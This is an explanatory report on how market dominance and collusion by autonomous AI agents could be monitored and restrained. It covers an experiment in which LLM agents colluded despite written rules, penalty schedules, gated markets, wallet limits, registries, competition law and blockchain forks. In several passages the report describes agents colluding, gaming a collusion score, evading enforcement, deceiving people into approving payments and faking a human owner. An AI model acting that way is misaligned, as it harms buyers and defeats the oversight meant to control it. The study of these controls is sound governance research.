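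The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, each agent's prompt prohibited collusion, dividing up the market and holding back output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the agent's decisions. In the third, a separate program watched the market and imposed penalties under a public schedule called a governance graph, which lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them.

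The program checked for firms that changed their output together, outputs that stayed too similar, high concentration and firms that specialised in one product. It first issued a warning. If the pattern continued, it fined the firm 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend a firm for several rounds. A firm could earn credits against its fines by making both products again. The agents saw their own standing and their rival's before every decision.

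Penalties should deter collusion if

$$pS\geq \pi_C-\pi_N,$$

where *p* is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty, and the right side is the extra profit per round from colluding instead of competing. In the original version of the market, collusion was worth about 360 a round to each firm (1,800 instead of 1,440). If the only penalty were a fine of 35% of one round's profit, or 630, it would have to follow collusion at least 57% of the time. With a fine of 100%, 20% would be enough.

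Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with copies of themselves and with each other. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition. They scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the levels expected from ordinary competition.

| Outcome | No rules | Written rules only | Enforced rules |
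|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written rules alone made no reliable difference. They lowered the average score for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score for all six pairings, which is good evidence that penalties can change what such agents do. The program still had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the agents didn't comply just from reading the schedule.

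It is less clear that buyers benefited, because the main results cover market structure and profits, not the prices buyers paid. The score measures concentration and specialisation, and firms received notices to diversify, so an agent could improve its score without competing any harder. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. With the original market's costs and demand, the price stays at 70, the same as when each firm is the only seller of the product it makes more cheaply. Each firm earns 1,500 a round, still more than the 1,440 it would earn by competing, but the collusion score is 0, which counts as clean. The program might still have detected that the firms' outputs were suspiciously alike.

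The enforcer also had advantages that it wouldn't have in an open environment. It dealt with exactly two known firms, could take fines directly from their profits, and didn't have to handle a firm leaving and returning under another name. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest further tests with larger markets, firms that come and go, and agents that learn to stay under the thresholds.

### Separating the powers of agents

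An agent that could rewrite the schedule of penalties could exempt itself, so some designers want to separate the power to make rules from the power to carry them out and to judge violations. In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), agents propose rules and vote on them, and the result becomes a smart contract. Software then does the work within that contract, and humans judge what went wrong. Every agent has a responsible human owner, who bears its penalties and receives its rewards.

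Agents may set the budget, deadline and quality standard for a job, but only humans can change the minimum deposit, the number of votes a decision needs or the threshold for freezing an agent. A dominant seller in the computing market could propose a contract that suited its own processors, but it couldn't raise the threshold for freezing it. Some freezes are automatic, so they would work even if the human judges did nothing.

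The separation works only if the list of owners is accurate. If one owner secretly controls 600 of 1,000 agents, it can use some to win the votes and others to bid for the work. The design also depends on most owners being reasonable and on tracing every agent to a human, which is difficult in an open environment. It has no obvious way to handle an agent whose owner has died.

In Ruan and Zhang's system, built-in official agents register members, run debates, inspect the process and turn decisions into code. These officials can't vote or put up deposits, but everyone has to trust whoever supplied them, at least until agents can elect their own. Ruan and Zhang leave such elections to future work. Their April 2026 paper describes an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents that share a limited pool of resources, but the experiment was still in progress and had no results.

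The working paper *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) combines separated powers with deposits and a progressive tax against monopolies. It leaves the tax rates and the HHI (market concentration) thresholds to later research, although these largely determine whether such a tax would work. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its author belongs to a foundation whose token would coordinate the economy the paper describes.

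### What limits cost honest agents

A limit can hurt buyers when the largest seller is also the cheapest. Suppose buyers need 1,000 processor hours a day, and one efficient seller charges $1.00 an hour while the others charge $1.30. Buyers pay $1,000 a day if the efficient seller supplies all the hours, but $1,225 if a cap limits it to 25% of them.

The extra $225 a day is a kind of insurance. Without the cap, the efficient seller might drive out its rivals and then charge $1.50, which would cost buyers $1,500 a day. If buyers compare only long-run daily bills, the cap is worth having when the chance of this is above 45%. That chance would have to be higher if rivals could return quickly after a price rise, since the expensive period would be short. A cap therefore makes more sense where rivals can't easily return, for instance because the dominant seller has bought all the available processors.

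Rules against specialisation can waste money too. In the original version of the market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rebuilt, a rule that pushes both firms to make both products adds 10 to the cost of every unit from the more expensive producer. The extra cost may be worthwhile if competition lowers prices, but it is wasted if the firms only rearrange their output to satisfy the rule.

A limit that some owners can evade may be worse than no limit. If each unit earns $50 before the squared fee, an honest owner who keeps 60 units in one wallet earns $3,000, pays $3,600 and loses $600. An owner who splits 60 units evenly across six wallets pays $600 and keeps $2,400. The honest owner will eventually sell, perhaps to the dishonest one, and the market will look more equal while the real concentration rises. The fee would favour owners who are good at hiding their holdings, and the figures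 that might reveal the problem would become less reliable.

Where nobody can identify owners, charges on actions and deposits for each job at least treat honest and dishonest agents alike. Caps and progressive fees are more promising for services that can't evade them by taking new names without losing customers. An anonymous buyer loses nothing by opening a new wallet, but a payment facilitator that split into six would have to persuade sellers to connect to each new service.

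## Who could monitor and enforce without a central authority?

A payment facilitator can turn a seller away and Circle can freeze a wallet, but neither can see the whole computing market or has a duty to watch it. To limit a dominant agent, somebody has to notice it, decide that it has gone too far, and be able to stop it. Four groups might do this: operators of markets that admit only registered agents, participants who agree on shared standards, developers and companies that give agents their wallets, and courts and regulators acting through businesses that agents need.

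Only courts and regulators already have tools that work on an agent whose owner won't cooperate. These tools are crude, and agents can often evade them. Evasion is less of a problem when an agent is trying to dominate a system than when it is stealing, because an agent has to operate at a large scale to dominate.

### Markets that admit only registered agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose moving trade between agents into markets with restricted access. A fully insulated market would have no connection to the open internet, the ordinary financial system or critical infrastructure. They consider a semi-permeable market more practical. Its designers would know, monitor and control every channel in and out. For example, an agent that sharpens satellite images would get them from an approved data service, and a person might have to approve its payments to anyone outside the market.

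To enter the market, an agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to its verified legal owner and listed in a central directory. It would also register a role, such as data analyst, and get only the access that role requires. Most limits that fail against disposable wallets would work here. The market could count an owner's six wallets as one buyer, and an agent whose credentials were revoked couldn't easily return under another name.

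Such a market is useful only if agents can affect the world outside it, but every channel that lets them do so can also be used to bypass the controls. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They want people to verify consequential actions but doubt that people could keep up. The x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted on Base come to 388,000 a day, worth about $21,000 in total. If each check took 30 seconds, reviewing them all would take more than 400 people working eight-hour days.

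Tomašev and colleagues concede that the operator would also become a centre of power that others could capture. They propose several independent overseers with the authority to investigate and intervene. Licensed private auditors and insurers could also compete to provide some of the oversight.

The protection that overseers provide depends on their voting rule. If there are *n* overseers and freezing an agent takes *k* votes, someone who wants to freeze an honest rival has to control *k* overseers. Someone who wants to protect a dominant agent has to control *n* − *k* + 1, which leaves fewer than *k* free to vote for a freeze. Raising *k* by one therefore means that a wrongful freeze requires control of one more overseer, but blocking a justified freeze requires control of one fewer.

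With five overseers and a majority rule, either kind of capture requires three overseers. If each had an independent 10% chance of coming under someone's control, the chance of at least three doing so would be below 1%. But the risks wouldn't be independent if all five got their income from trading fees and one agent accounted for 60% of the trade.

Owners who dislike a gated market's rules can also stay outside it. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements that leave no safe havens for misaligned agents, but that would be hard to achieve when anyone can trade on a permissionless blockchain from anywhere. Gated markets could work well for banks, hospitals and others that need to know who they are dealing with, but they would do little about an agent that never applied to join.

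### Shared standards that nobody has to adopt

Participants could instead govern themselves. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same domain. An agent would connect to shared infrastructure, find others that follow the same standards, and verify that they do. A careful buyer could then refuse to trade with agents without the right credentials, and would not need anyone's permission to do so.

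Most of the technical parts already exist. A decentralised identifier is a name that an agent can prove is its own by signing with a private key. A verifiable credential is a statement about the agent, such as which company it belongs to, signed by an issuer. The World Wide Web Consortium approved decentralised identifiers as a web standard in 2022.

ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for Ethereum, sets out three public registries for agents' identities, customers' ratings and independent checks of agents' work. Each identity is a transferable token, so an owner can sell an agent's reputation along with the agent. ERC-8004 also acknowledges that attackers could inflate the ratings by creating many fake identities, known as a Sybil attack.

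Registration figures, such as the 386,665 identities that Jin and colleagues counted in one public registry, are a poor measure of how many agents have an owner who can answer for them. An entry doesn't prove that an agent is running, and agents can register themselves. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, in which agents listed themselves on two registries and published files with contact instructions for other agents. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of agents that use decentralised identifiers.

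The missing pieces are mostly institutions, starting with a credential issuer that everyone trusts. A company can issue credentials to its own agents but has no reason to issue them to agents it doesn't control, and agents that people run on their own machines have no obvious issuer. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding may be best placed to take on this role, but none has done so.

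Nobody can halt trading across platforms either. The platforms' operators would first have to agree on what triggers a halt and when to resume. They would also need to know whether an operator that stopped everyone's business by mistake would be liable for the losses. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together to settle these questions.

Population-wide monitoring lacks an operator for a different reason. In an open environment, nobody sits between buyers and sellers and can see their trades, as the platform does on an exchange run by a federation of firms. Participants could pool their own records, but methods for doing this are at an early stage.

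These gaps persist partly because of a free-rider problem. Suppose a monitor costs $5,000 a year and would save each of 100 sellers $200. Together the sellers would save $20,000, but none would pay $5,000 alone to save $200, and each would prefer that the others pay. Reid and colleagues warn that such infrastructure will be much harder to add once many agents depend on arrangements that lack it.

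A dominant agent has the least reason to join a voluntary standards scheme. Members could refuse to trade with outsiders, which would penalise them if the members made up most of the market. But established sellers could do the same to keep out a cheaper newcomer, and competition authorities might treat the refusal as an illegal boycott. Voluntary standards are therefore most useful for helping honest participants recognise one another, and don't provide a fair way to judge an agent that has grown too large.

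### Restrictions on an agent's wallet

It may be easier to restrict agents before they start trading. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that developers should test agents before giving them wallets. The tests would look for a tendency to create fraudulent contracts, buy things on illegal markets or hide payments through mixers, which are services that pool many users' coins to obscure where they came from. Developers would also test agents they don't plan to give wallets to, because an agent may learn to open one by itself.

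Developers could limit how much money an agent can hold in its wallet and how much it can spend. They could also use a multi-signature wallet, which releases money only when a person or a more trusted agent signs along with the agent.

Two incidents show how spending limits on agents' wallets could help. Marino and Juels report that an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000 in ether, Ethereum's currency. A daily limit of $500 would have kept either loss to $500 that day. An agent couldn't avoid such a limit by opening more wallets, because the money would still be in the restricted one.

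Income is harder to restrict because an agent can create another address for free and ask its customers to pay there. An owner who wants to dominate the computing market also has no reason to set a limit. Wallet restrictions therefore protect owners from their agents much better than they protect a market from such an owner.

Wallet providers could require tests and limits, but developers can use open-source tools instead. The network itself can't apply special rules to agents unless it can recognise them. Marino and Juels want extra controls to apply only to agents, so that other blockchain users will accept the controls. But they stress that an agent's transactions may look just like a person's.

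Testing also has limits. A test can show that an agent has an ability, but Reid and colleagues point out that it can't rule out a hidden one. A tendency to accumulate power might also appear only after months of trading against real rivals. The tests that Marino and Juels cite measure whether agents exploit flaws in smart contracts or fall for fraud, which are easier to observe than such a tendency.

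Another proposal is to put kill switches in smart contracts that agents create. Nobody can normally change a contract's code after it goes live, so the switch has to be there from the start. Somebody also has to hold the key to it. A fraudulent agent would leave the switch out, and an honest seller that included one would have to worry about a rival getting the key.

### Businesses that agents depend on

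An agent with its own wallet still needs processors to run on, and many of the people it pays will want ordinary money. Marino and Juels write that authorities can intervene at the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency and at the companies that hold customers' private keys. Many of these businesses must identify their customers. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 American law, requires the stablecoin issuers it covers to be able to freeze balances when they receive a lawful order.

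Marino and Juels suggest that platforms could ask for proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint check on a phone, when a transaction looks unusual. Platforms could try this before resorting to a freeze. Marino and Juels add that researchers should study how agents might deceive people into approving transactions without looking at them.

Hu and Fangting compare this sort of enforcement to quarantine. Nobody can remove a feral agent from a blockchain, but websites can delist it, stablecoin issuers can freeze its money and data services can refuse its requests.

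An agent can avoid some of these controls by using exchanges in countries with weak rules, stablecoins whose issuers make fewer checks, or mixers. It may also move funds before the controls can be applied. If it can exchange its USDC for another cryptocurrency in a minute and the issuer takes a day to act on a court order, the wallet may hold no USDC by the time the issuer freezes it.

Sanctions enforced by companies can reduce the use of a decentralised service without shutting it down, as happened with Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that runs on smart contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. Circle froze USDC at the listed addresses, and several companies blocked access to the service. Its use fell sharply, but the contracts kept running. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because contracts that nobody can own or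 change weren't property under the sanctions law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later.

Incomplete enforcement can still limit how large an agent becomes. Suppose that cloud companies with 90% of the processors refuse to serve a certain agent. It can still run, copy itself and commit fraud on the other 10%, since it needs only one willing supplier to do so. But it can't control more than 10% of the processors, however rich it is, and it would need most of the suppliers to dominate the market.

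This works only if the companies can recognise the agent. The agent could hide by paying people to rent processors in their own names, or by spreading its orders among many small firms. The companies also have their own interests. A cloud company that sells its own agents might be quick to treat a competitor's agent as suspicious, so someone independent would have to review its refusals.

### Giving every agent an owner that courts can find

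Courts could act more easily if every agent belonged to a legal entity with known owners. The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, that Arbel and colleagues propose would own property, make contracts and answer lawsuits in its own name. In the computing market, it could work like this:

1. A person registers an A-corp and publicly discloses who owns it. A later change of owner takes effect only once the registry records it.
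2. The registry lists the public keys of the agents that may act for the A-corp, along with any limits. One agent might have authority to spend up to $10,000 on processors until the end of the year.
3. When the agent places an order, it presents a signed credential. The seller's software checks this against the registry in a fraction of a second and rejects any order beyond the agent's authority.
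4. If the agent causes harm, the victim can sue the A-corp, and a court can seize its assets. The A-corp can't escape by blaming one of its agents, because every action with a valid credential counts as its own.

A competition authority could also use the registry to add up the holdings of all the A-corps that each owner controls. If one owner had sixty A-corps, each with 1% of the market, the public record would show a single 60% share rather than sixty that appear unrelated.

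Arbel and colleagues don't think people would adopt registration widely enough by choice. People whom an agent injures by accident have no chance to choose a registered one. Some agents will lie about their identity, some buyers and sellers want secrecy, and others would rather not know who they are dealing with. The proposal would therefore require agents to register if they take economically significant actions, and require businesses to check their credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. A lighter version would cover only high-risk sectors such as finance and healthcare.

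An unregistered agent could still exist, but it would have trouble buying processors from legitimate sellers. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a person without a bank account. The agent would also have to split its assets with any copy it made, or leave the copy with none.

Their design is deliberately a poor fit for permissionless networks. They advise against building the registry on a blockchain, because the registry is meant to let the state identify owners. An anonymous seller on a permissionless network has no business licence to lose and may be willing to serve anyone who pays.

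A second difficulty is that Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which protects owners' personal assets. Suppose an A-corp makes $50,000 by cornering the market for a week, pays that out to its owner and has $2,000 left. If a court later awards $80,000 in damages, the victims may get only $2,000 unless the law lets them recover the payout. Compulsory insurance would help. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that insurers could charge risky agents more and refuse to cover those without adequate controls, which would also give insurers a reason to monitor them.

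An agent's registered owner may not be real. Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir, and then looked for ways to defeat it. In their final attack, an agent buys identity credentials, pays people to take biometric checks and invents an owner for itself, so its documents are all in order but no real person is behind them. This is speculation, but the more an owner's identity allows an agent to do, the more useful a false one becomes.

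Giving agents a legal way to hold property might also help them accumulate it. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go to somebody anyway, and that governments could tax A-corps or let them grow only as they prove trustworthy. This is reasonable as long as governments act before the largest A-corps have much influence over them.

### Whether competition law covers an ownerless agent

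Competition law has dealt with dominant firms for more than a century, but dominance alone isn't illegal in the United States or the European Union. American law prohibits gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, and EU law prohibits abusing a dominant position. An agent that won 60% of the computing market by charging less would probably break neither rule, but it might break both if it bought up idle processors to keep them from its rivals.

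The usual rules seem workable when an agent has an owner. EU law treats companies under common control as a single undertaking, so splitting a business into sixty parts doesn't hide its size from a regulator that finds the connection. But the owner's instructions to the agent may still be vague. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, and asks what limits that instruction implies. He warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

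As written, EU competition law seems more likely than American law to cover an agent with no owner. EU courts define an undertaking as any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status, which could arguably include a program that sells computing time. The main American antitrust statute applies to "persons", including corporations and associations. A program is neither, though a court might look for people behind it.

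A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that runs its affairs through smart contracts, usually by letting token holders vote. The American derivatives regulator sued one of these, a trading platform called Ooki DAO, and delivered the papers through the website's help chat and forum. Nobody appeared in its defence. In 2023 the court treated it as an unincorporated association, imposed a penalty of about $644,000 and ordered the website to shut down.

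Ooki DAO had human members who voted, but if an agent's developer has died, there may be nobody who can carry out an order to stop trading, and a fine would be just as hard to collect. The law is therefore weaker in its remedies than in its prohibitions, and a regulator would again have to turn to hosts, exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

Cartel law may not cover agents that raise prices together without communicating. American and EU rules generally require some form of agreement or coordination between firms. Two agents that divide a market after watching each other's sales, as in the simulation by Lin and colleagues, might not meet that requirement even if both have owners.

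Official publications in 2026 describe the risks but don't settle who should enforce limits in open environments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 30 countries support, finds that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail, and that interactions between agents add risks. In January, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a model governance framework for organisations that deploy agents. The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues identifies gaps that no company or voluntary group can close, but makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything.

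Arbel and colleagues note that the US states of Wyoming and Tennessee let DAOs register as legal entities. This makes a DAO easier to sue, but only if it registers.

### When a network's users step in

Blockchain users can sometimes do what no company or court can, by changing the software they all run. The best-known example began with The DAO, an investment fund. In the spring of 2016, investors put in ether worth about $150 million, roughly a seventh of all ether at the time. A smart contract held the money, and the investors were to vote on how to spend it.

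On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the fund's contract to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million, into a copy of the fund. The contract paid out money before it updated the balance, so the same investor could withdraw repeatedly. The contract's rules kept the ether in the copy for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to respond.

Ethereum's developers first proposed that miners refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. They dropped the plan after researchers found that attackers could use the change to clog the network. The developers then wrote a version of the software that moved the ether into a new contract, where investors could claim refunds. This was a hard fork, a change that computers running the old software don't accept. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, a large majority of the vote supported the fork, but the voters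 held only about a twentieth of all ether.

The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Most miners and exchanges adopted the new software. A minority refused because they believed nobody should be able to rewrite the results of a contract. They kept the old network going as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the stolen coins. Anyone who owned ether before the split now owned coins on both networks.

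So a network without an owner can act against a single account, but the conditions in that case were unusually favourable. Everyone could see where the money was, it couldn't move for weeks, and a large share of users had something to lose. A dominant agent would be a much harder target because it could spread its money over many wallets and move it in minutes, and users might disagree about whether it had done anything wrong.

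Ethereum's users have also been reluctant to repeat the intervention. In 2017 somebody accidentally disabled code that many wallets shared, locking up more than 500,000 ether. The owners asked for another software change to recover the ether, but the proposal met strong opposition and never took effect.

Ethereum uses proof of stake, so a rich agent could influence the outcome of a fork by staking its coins on the branch that leaves it alone. But which branch people use would also depend on Circle, which holds one dollar in reserve for each USDC it issues. A fork would create two copies of every token but no more dollars, so Circle would have to choose which branch's tokens to redeem. An agent that kept its money in USDC on the other branch would be left with nothing.
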